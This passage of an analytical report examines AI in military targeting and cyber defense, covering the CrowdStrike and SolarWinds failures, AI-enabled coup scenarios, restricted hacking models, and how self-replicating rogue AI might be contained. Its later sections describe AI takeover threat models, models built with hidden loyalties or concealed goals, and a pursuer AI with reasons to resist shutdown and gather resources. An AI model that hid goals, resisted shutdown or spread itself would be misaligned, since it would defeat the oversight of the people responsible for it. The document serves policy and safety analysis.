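Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review each target and that this will lead to mistakes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people relying on it too heavily, rather than the machines' autonomy. If so, requiring a person's approval may do little beyond determining who is blamed.

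Giving reviewers more time would solve only part of the problem. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for a day, which a large military could staff. But if ten of the targets are mistakes and eight of those come from outdated records, reviewers who catch 90% of the errors they can see will stop about two. The other eight will get through however long the review takes, because the reviewers rely on the same records as the software.

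This is the strongest objection to leaving the choice with people, but it has a partial answer. A command can test whether its reviewers are really checking by adding known errors to their queue. Airport security services do this with X-ray screeners, whose machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a scan of an ordinary bag. If reviewers caught 300 planted errors in a row, the command could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to include stale records, or the test would not cover the failure that apparently mattered at Minab.

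An institution also has to check results. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Defense and State Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks a decision afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine made it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Officials called both tragic. These cases support her view that the institution has to answer for such errors whatever software it uses.

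Software can still increase the number of errors by making strikes more frequent. If a new system halves the share of strikes that go wrong but the military carries out four times as many, twice as many strikes go wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, which rose after the system was introduced. The rise does not prove that Maven caused the harm, but it does not support the hope that better data would make war safer for civilians.

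*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, complains that no rule forces the Pentagon to pause, submit to an independent audit and give a public account after an attack does grave harm to civilians. A mandatory pause is reasonable for a campaign of planned strikes, but it would be dangerous for a missile defense under fire, so the command would need another battery ready to take over.

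Institutions can also lose sight of their aims. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly warned Washington that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets, while the war continued. Feldstein thinks leaders had mistaken the number of strikes for progress toward victory. This did not require software with goals of its own. The command had a tool that was very good at producing targets, and counting strikes was easier than deciding what they should achieve.

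### Britain's call for human control

On November 30, 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the call, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The proposed agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

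Burnham was responding mainly to AI that helps to build more capable AI. The MP Liam Byrne had asked him about that and about defending the country against AI-enabled attacks (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham read from a letter the AI Security Institute had sent the day before, which said it was highly uncertain whether AI could become able to improve itself without any human involvement. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

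Governments will find it easier to endorse human control than to agree on what it means. If it means that a person approves every action, a ship's gun in automatic mode breaks the rule, and so might the agents planned for Britain's Cyber Shield. A looser definition, in which people set the limits and can switch the system off, could allow both, but it could also allow a targeting process in which an officer approves a strike based on a record that is years out of date. An agreement would have to cover what the person knew and had time to check, and inspectors would need access to military records that governments rarely share.

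## Failures and power risks of defenses with broad authority

A defensive system can make the same mistake on millions of computers within minutes, before people can intervene, as happened in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. In the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, spies used trusted monitoring software to enter their targets' networks. Neither case involved an AI agent, but a defensive AI that covered many domains would need access similar to what these programs had, whether or not it had goals of its own.

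### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security product Falcon installs a program called a sensor on every computer it protects. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and can block malicious ones. It loads early during startup so that malware cannot start first. When an ordinary program fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer.

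New versions of the sensor go through long testing. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules to respond to new attack methods without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files.

In February 2024 the company had added a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition listed 21 values to check, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to look there. The automated tests didn't check that position either, and the program that checked new files was written as if the sensor supplied all 21 values.

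On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in the 21st position of its sensor's list. The next time Windows reported activity on one of the channels the sensor monitored, the sensor read past the end of the list and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines had already received it and crashed again whenever they restarted.

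Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). The effects were much larger than that share suggests because many of the machines ran essential services. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) lists grounded flights, broadcasters off the air and people without access to health care or banking. Staff often had to repair computers one at a time. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* includes starting each computer from a USB drive among the options. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

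CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It also began testing every new rule, instead of stress-testing only the first of each type, and hired two outside companies to review its code. These measures make similar bugs less likely. To limit the damage from undiscovered bugs, CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and to the rest in stages, and it lets customers choose where and when to install them.

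### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds's Orion software helps organizations monitor and manage their networks, and US government agencies used it widely. In 2020 hackers hid malware in its updates. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, customers installed the malware themselves when they logged in to the company's website, typed a password and waited for the update.

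The Sunburst malware stayed inactive for a while to avoid detection, then contacted the attackers' server for instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service, it let them steal files, run commands and alter the infected machine, and they disguised its activity as normal network traffic. Although Orion was mostly used for monitoring, the attackers could do much more from the computers that ran it.

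According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), SolarWinds said that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers might have installed the malicious code. The attackers pursued only some of these customers, mainly for espionage, and GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* counts the federal government among the high-value targets.

Infected SolarWinds updates went out from March 2020, but the compromise did not become public until December. The security company FireEye uncovered it after detecting a break-in at its own network, in which the intruders stole about 300 of its private software tools. SolarWinds' customers had no obvious sign of trouble for about nine months, whereas CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong.

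### One system or several

If a defender can act on any computer, its errors can damage any computer, and a thief who steals its access can act on any computer too. Shared software makes these failures happen in many places at once, so a hospital whose computers have crashed may be unable to send its patients to a neighboring hospital because the computers there have crashed too.

Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and any security product has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that disables every computer it protects. The company can install one product on all of them or install each of four products on 250 computers.

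| | One product | Four independent products | Four products, with 10% of failures from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one outage in a year | 1% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Chance that all 1,000 computers fail that year | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of computers disabled per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting computers among several products replaces a rare total outage with more frequent small ones, but doesn't reduce the average number of failed computers. This is better for most organizations, because losing 250 of 1,000 computers is inconvenient, while losing all of them can stop work entirely. If the harm grows with the square of the number of failed computers, four independent products cut the average harm to about a quarter.

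The last column of the table shows that a shared cause behind only a tenth of the failures makes a total outage 100,000 times as likely as it would be with independent products. Four products are not independent if they share a code library or cloud provider, or if one supplier writes the rules for all of them. The same trick could work on all AI services built on one language model, even if different companies sell them.

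Using several suppliers can increase the risk of theft. If a thief who controls any one product can reach the whole network, a company with four products has nearly four times the yearly risk of a company with one. Several suppliers help against theft only if the company also divides its network so that each product can reach only its own part.

### What central defenders do better

Central defenders see more and can respond together. On December 13, 2020, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered all federal civilian agencies to check their networks and immediately disconnect Orion, SolarWinds' hacked software, according to APMdigest's *SolarWinds Orion Hacked at Multiple US Government Agencies*. CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence then formed a group to coordinate the response. Agencies had prepared poorly on their own. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites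 a review in which none of 23 agencies had fully adopted the recommended safeguards against compromised suppliers.

A company like CrowdStrike can also learn from an attack on one customer and protect all the others. Defenders working separately may never connect the evidence, just as separate services can each dismiss one step of a larger intrusion.

These are strong arguments for sharing information and coordinating decisions, but weaker ones for giving a single system the power to act everywhere. CISA did not need control of every agency's computers to get Orion disconnected, because it could order the agencies to disconnect it and their staff could do so. Waiting for staff to carry out an order is too slow when an attack encrypts files within minutes, and an agency that ignores the order leaves a gap. For fast attacks, each agency could run its own preapproved containment and still report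 what it detects to CISA.

Pooling records of activity on every government network would also be dangerous, because the records would be a valuable target for spies and would help an official who wanted to monitor political opponents.

### Who commands a defense that reaches everywhere

A defense system can do great harm while working as its operators intend. Suppose a national defense system could read the traffic on every network and disconnect any computer. A government could cut off a newspaper before an election and claim that the paper's computers were infected. The company that ran the system could read its rivals' messages. A faction of officers could block everyone else's communications for the few hours they needed to seize power.

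Limiting a system's goals offers little protection here, because an obedient service will work for whoever controls it. Limits on authority and information do protect people. For example, a service that can only flag suspicious logins cannot disconnect a newspaper, even if ordered to.

In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three ways AI could help a small group take power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

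One risk is that leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal only to them. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If an unlawful order has to pass through ten officers who each independently have an 80% chance of obeying, there is only about an 11% chance that all ten obey. If one such officer can carry out the order with software, the chance is 80%. Real officers would not decide fully independently, since a leader planning a coup would choose loyal ones. But human approval can stop unlawful orders as well as catch technical errors, and removing people from a defensive system to make it faster also removes those who might refuse.

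The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation would pass it on until the military deployed one. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them. An army that bought its defenses from one supplier would be especially exposed, for the same reason that Orion's customers were.

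The third is exclusive access to powerful AI, which could let a few executives or officials use superior hacking tools to take over military robots that others had deployed. They might need to control only part of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

Davidson and his coauthors forecast how a coup could happen but cannot show how likely one is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that catastrophe would follow, and that a convincing account must explain why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson's paper partly explains this by showing how AI could replace the people whose refusal would stop a coup. It is less clear why courts, rival companies or other armed units would fail at the same time.

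In the discussion under the paper's summary, one reader objected that leaders might use the fear of a coup to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another worried about hackers impersonating a trusted official or secretly altering a model's training. This worry is credible because the SolarWinds attackers tampered with a product before its customers received it.

A third objection was that preventing human coups might be counterproductive. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A human takeover that ruled out an AI takeover would then be better than no human takeover whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeded 10%. Another participant answered that someone attempting a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power, without enough willing people to supervise it, so the attempt would make an AI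 takeover easier. This answer is persuasive for defensive systems, where the safeguards against both dangers overlap. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties could find either a loyalty to a human or a goal the system had acquired by itself.

### Strong cyber models for approved users

Exclusive access already exists in a milder form. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations, including CrowdStrike, Apple and Cisco, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders start finding flaws before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations. SecurityWeek noted that Anthropic did not name the new ones, though several announced that they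 had joined.

The program let a private company decide who could defend themselves first. CISA, which helps protect all of the American civilian government, got full access only in June and still lacked clear guidance from the White House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Confirmation that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access to the newer Mythos 5 came in September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026).

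The American government then overruled the company. On June 12 it barred all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, after Amazon told officials of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic found the rule so hard to follow that it withdrew both models from everyone, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Every defender who relied on the models lost them at the same time because of a political decision. Two weeks later, the government allowed more than 100 American organizations to use Mythos 5 again (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026), and it has since lifted the controls.

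The Stimson Center, a policy research group, argues that such restrictions concentrate power while doing little to make computers more secure. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that openly available models trail the best restricted ones by six to nine months. By that estimate, the head start that began in April would end between October 2026 and January 2027. The center would rather put the money and attention into fixing software faster, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind.

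Wider access has risks too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that these abilities will spread to competitors and eventually to open models, which would let small groups with less expertise disrupt important computer systems at a time of their choosing. Restricted access, however, gives a few organizations an advantage over everyone else. Early access for defenders is useful mainly if they fix the flaws they find. Until they do, a list of 10,000 serious flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

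Anthropic has since opened its program to many more defenders, though it still judges the applications. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, while its general models continue to block most cyber work. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, but only organizations can get permission for simulated attacks. Higher levels have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary.

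The company also offers a more bounded service, in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest patches without getting direct access to the model (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). This gives customers the defensive benefit without handing them a general hacking tool, but it makes them more dependent on one supplier.

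### Remedies and their costs

Staged updates would have greatly reduced the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty file crashed computers almost immediately. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the machines that failed, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But with two four-hour trial stages, most customers would get a new rule eight hours late, and attackers sometimes exploit a flaw within 90 minutes of the patch's release. Staging would probably not have stopped Sunburst, because the malware stayed inactive at first and the trial machines would have looked healthy.

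Separate approvals work only if the approver has independent evidence. Thousands of customers chose to install the infected update to SolarWinds' Orion software, but they had no practical way to see what was in it. A second team could provide a better check by building the program from the same source code and comparing the results. This could have exposed Sunburst, which the attackers inserted while SolarWinds' computers were building the software. The second team needs its own secure equipment, and every release has to wait for the comparison.

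Approvals can also protect against stolen credentials. If a large shutdown requires keys from two officials, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that both are stolen is 0.01%, provided the thefts are independent. If both officials keep their keys on the same server, the chance rises back to 1%. Requiring two keys also slows urgent responses, so a center might reserve the rule for actions that affect many computers.

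Buying from several suppliers limits the size of an outage, but staff must learn several products and combine their alerts. Attackers may also find gaps between the products' coverage.

Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access their job requires. An Orion server blocked from connecting to unfamiliar internet addresses could not have collected the attackers' instructions. An open connection also let the models in AISI's July test act against outsiders. But somebody has to maintain the list of permitted connections, and a mistake can block legitimate work.

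The same principle suggests moving security software out of the kernel, so that its failures no longer stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike says it is doing this as Windows adds support, but says a strong product still needs the kernel for some functions. A sensor outside the kernel may be able to monitor less activity and be easier for malware to disable.

A leader who wants to misuse a defensive system can try to remove its limits first. Davidson and his coauthors concede that a powerful leader could undo many safeguards, and put more trust in measures that nobody can remove alone. For example, the agency operating a national defense system could be barred from expanding its own permissions without a court's consent. The court would need a procedure for emergencies, and judges would have to understand the request well enough to decide whether to refuse it.

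## Studies of how self-replicating AI could be contained

The case for a defensive AI with few limits is strongest when the attacker is another AI that copies itself across rented or stolen computers and resists removal. Deleting most of the copies would not be enough, because the survivors could replace them. Suppose a million copies exist, their number doubles every three days, and defenders delete 99% of them in one day. The remaining 10,000 would grow back to a million in about 20 days.

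*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* places self-replicating AI at the edge of what organizations that deploy AI agents can govern. Once the copies are running on other people's computers, nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

Evaluations suggest that AI is getting close to being able to replicate itself. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models completed many of the separate steps. By October 2026, Zhou and Freeman had reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, and that models small enough to run on cheap household devices might be able to do so within months.

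*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, who objected that the researchers had launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines without passwords. This is a good reason to doubt that these models could spread through a well-protected network, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could spread among household devices, many of which have poor security. Anthropic expects the spread to be slow at first, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days.

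### Measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer considered only measures that might have global reach and that one country might take alone at short notice. For each, he listed the assumptions that would have to hold and judged how plausible they were. This method can expose a fatal weakness in a plan, but it cannot measure how well the plan would work.

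The most violent option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads exploded high above the Earth. At full strength, the pulse could put about 500 volts across a one-centimeter piece of metal, enough to ruin small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. One warhead would cover about 100,000 square kilometers at close to full strength, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. The pulse could also cripple the power grids and computers that people would need to fight the AI.

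Vermeer then considered shutting down the internet, which has no central switch. One approach is to disable the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organizations run them, and nine are based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably work for another day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also make the largest network companies stop advertising routes for traffic, or physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Both would need far more cooperation from other countries than disabling the root servers. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

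The third option is specialized AI, which Vermeer thought was more likely to work but highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would look for the rogue AI on infected computers and remove it.

Vermeer considers two kinds of software that could be used against a rogue AI, digital vermin and hunter-killer AI. He classes both as tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no agency, but the abilities he requires of them don't fit that label. Both would have to break into computers and establish themselves there, and the vermin would have to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI. He treats an off-switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

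The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data center. Its pessimistic conclusions therefore apply to drastic action by one country without preparation. Vermeer expected that countries that had planned together beforehand would have better options, and he emphasized preventing such a crisis most.

### An exercise with a rogue AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack.

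The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. In the second stage of the exercise, Smith and colleagues told them that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Many participants then thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The designers chose how far the agents spread, so this finding doesn't show how likely such a situation is. The exercise is better evidence about what officials would find missing. Participants prioritized faster analysis of cyberattacks, infrastructure that can withstand them, and a response plan written in advance, none of which requires an AI agent.

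Not knowing who was responsible would also make it dangerous to release a pursuer system, an AI that finds and disables another AI that is spreading out of control. If the United States released one and it entered Chinese computers, China might reasonably take it for an attack.

Governments have not settled when they would take such a step. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if the AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Officials therefore have the least evidence for acting early, when action works best.

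### Why a pursuer might be necessary

The argument for using AI agents to hunt hostile software predates today's language models. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), a design for NATO, proposed swarms of friendly agents, or "goodware", that would secretly patrol networks, find enemy malware and destroy it. It argued that without them, NATO's command and communications systems would not survive a determined and sophisticated enemy.

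*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes how a military AI could divide itself among computers across the internet and recover from attempts to remove it. The paper recommends defensive AI and "analogue resilience", which would let essential services continue without networked computers.

The rogue AI would act at machine speed and change its methods when defenders found them. Its copies might be on millions of computers whose owners were unaware of it. Defenders who had to contact each owner would fall behind, so they would need a system with similar abilities. Giving a bounded service any of those abilities would remove at least one of its limits.

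| What a pursuer must do | Why | Limits it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Nobody has a list of the infected computers | Information, duration |
| Adapt | The rogue AI changes its code and hiding places | Memory |
| Spread | New copies keep appearing on new computers | Computing power |
| Act without the owners' agreement | Owners may be unaware, unreachable or unwilling | Authority |

The limit on the goal disappears as well. A service can finish removing a known file from 4,000 listed computers, but not every copy everywhere, because nobody can prove that the last one is gone. That leaves only the limit on the task, which is weak because hunting an intelligent opponent may require almost any skill.

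NATO's proposal was milder because its agents would work on NATO's own systems with the owner's consent, which a system pursuing self-replicating AI worldwide would not have. A security operations center that approves certain containment actions in advance also relies on the owner's consent.

### How a pursuer could become a second threat

An AI that pursues rogue copies fails if somebody turns it off or takes away its computers while any of those copies remain. It would therefore have reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, which the limits were supposed to prevent.

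According to Vermeer, a hunter/killer must be strong enough to defeat the rogue AI and must also remain under human control or share human aims. He suspects that meeting both requirements may be impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly concludes that an effective hunter/killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

Vermeer does think that greater computing power might make up for the restrictions that keep the pursuer under control. The rogue AI would have to use hacked devices, while a government could give the pursuer whole data centers. This advantage would help most if the pursuer stayed in those data centers and worked on infected machines remotely, because its operators could still switch it off. But Vermeer also suggests releasing specialized AI first and shutting down the internet afterward. The shutdown would disconnect a remote pursuer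 from the infected machines, and the operators from any pursuer that had copied itself onto them.

Small faults are also more dangerous in software that copies itself. Suppose digital vermin have spread to ten million computers, and one copy in a million ignores the command to stop. Ten copies would remain after the command. If they double every three days and pass on the fault, there would be ten million again in about 60 days, and none would obey the command. Vermin that modify themselves are more likely to develop such faults.

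The rogue AI might also take over a program sent to pursue it. It would then have a tool built to break into computers, much as the SolarWinds hackers gained the access that a trusted monitoring program had.

### Bounded ways to slow the spread

Defenders can cut off what a rogue AI depends on without tracking down the AI itself. An AI on rented computers needs an account and a way to pay. Cloud companies can check customers' identities more carefully and close suspicious accounts, and banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze its money. The company that runs a model can also cut off anyone who uses it through the company's service. When Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that hackers were using Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, it banned their accounts over about ten days. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on stolen computers.

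Other measures are needed when the AI runs on hacked computers. Patches close the flaws that let it in, and network companies can filter its traffic. Filtering should be easier than it was with older worms, because each copy has to bring or download a whole model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, more than 400,000 times the size of the Welchia worm of 2003, which was about ten kilobytes. Millions of people download models for ordinary reasons, but devices such as smart ovens rarely need to.

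These measures do not have to catch every copy at once. If the number of copies would double every *T* days without any defense, and defenders have patched a share *p* of the vulnerable devices, the number falls as long as the average copy survives for less than

*T*/((1 − *p*) ln 2)

days. The table gives that maximum survival time.

| Doubling time without defense | No devices patched | Half patched | 80% patched |
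|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.3 days | 8.7 days | 22 days |
| 1 day | 1.4 days | 2.9 days | 7.2 days |
| 3 hours | 4.3 hours | 8.7 hours | 22 hours |

If copies double every three days and half the devices have patches, companies and owners have more than a week to find and clean a typical infected device, which they could plausibly do. If copies double every three hours, only automatic measures approved in advance would be fast enough. The case for a pursuer therefore depends heavily on how fast the AI spreads, and the slow growth that Anthropic expects would favor bounded measures. However, the formula assumes that patched devices stay safe, and an AI that kept finding new flaws would make them vulnerable again.

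Slowing the spread this way might never remove the last copy. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to harden systems and to prepare for a world where such replicators are "here to stay". Defenders would then keep the numbers low indefinitely, as health agencies do with many diseases. Recovery would also need patience, because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns, a rogue AI might survive unnoticed in equipment that people had shut down and return when they restored it.

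Hardening could also protect the systems where an attack would do the most harm, even if copies of the AI survived elsewhere. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so it would not be all-powerful. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a response to their work, points out that such protection would also work against a criminal or a government using an obedient AI. A pursuer aimed at one rogue AI would not protect against either of these.

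### The worm that hunted a worm

Someone has already tried something like a pursuer, using one worm to remove another. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

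Welchia did a lot of damage anyway. It searched for new targets so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, including the shared US Navy and Marine Corps network, and it disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Later that year it infected cash machines. Its author had no way to call it back, and it restarted computers without their owners' consent.

Welchia was not an agent. It had a fixed task and an end date, and it could not learn or plan. It caused harm because it had no limits on its authority or on its use of other people's resources. A modern program that pursued self-replicating AI might search more carefully, but it would lack both of those limits and several that Welchia had.

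From November 2008, computers infected with Conficker, a Windows worm, checked 250 internet addresses a day for instructions, using a formula that produced a new list each day. Microsoft, other companies and independent researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, worked out the formula and had the addresses registered or blocked before the worm's makers could use them.

The makers responded in March 2009 with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national domains. Each infected computer tried 500 of them. If the group missed a single address, about 1% of the infected computers, or 50,000 out of five million, would check it that day. The group had to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and largely succeeded.

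Every part of that work was bounded, and the group never touched an infected computer. It couldn't have ordered the worm to delete itself, because Conficker accepted only instructions with its makers' digital signature. In its review, the group said its main success was keeping the makers from controlling the infected computers and its main failure was not getting those computers cleaned. Microsoft still found Conficker on 1.7 million machines in late 2011.

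### Removal with a judge's permission

Courts can fill part of that gap by giving permission when owners have not. Since 2016, American rules have let one judge approve a remote search of hacked computers in many parts of the country. In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of e-mail servers. It did not install patches or look for other malware, so some servers may have remained open to a new attack.

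Two later operations removed malware through its own control systems. In August 2023 the FBI redirected traffic from Qakbot, criminal malware that had infected more than 700,000 computers, to servers that sent out a removal program. Criminals were distributing a new version by December. French investigators found that another program, PlugX, would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no harm, obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from 4,258 American computers by January 2025.

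In these operations, a judge approved a particular action on a defined group of computers for a set period, and investigators knew beforehand what the removal command would do. A judge could not review a pursuer this way, because it would choose its methods as it went along.

### Where the precedents stop applying

Investigators could learn how the Conficker and PlugX malware behaved by studying captured copies, but a rogue AI might act differently on every computer. It could also abandon a method as soon as defenders blocked it, and it might have no central server to seize and no built-in command to delete itself.

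American warrants don't cover computers in countries that refuse to cooperate. This gap was tolerable with the PlugX malware, because cleaning 4,258 American computers protected their owners whatever happened elsewhere. But a self-replicating AI that survived in one uncooperative country could spread back to all the others.

The other difference is speed. The PlugX warrants spanned about five months, which is far too slow if copies double every three days. Governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance which courts may approve removals, what evidence they need and how foreign requests will work. These arrangements would not require a lead in technology, unlike the unopposed preparation that Drexler hoped for.

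AI services could also shorten the technical work. One could analyze a captured copy of the rogue AI, another could write a removal tool for that version, and a third could test the tool on ordinary computers before a judge approved its use. People could check the result of each job, and the services would need no authority over infected machines. The work would have to be repeated whenever the rogue AI changed its methods. If it did so every few hours, the tools would usually be out of date, and defenders would have to rely on measures that work without recognizing each version, such as patching, closing accounts and disconnecting infected parts of a network.
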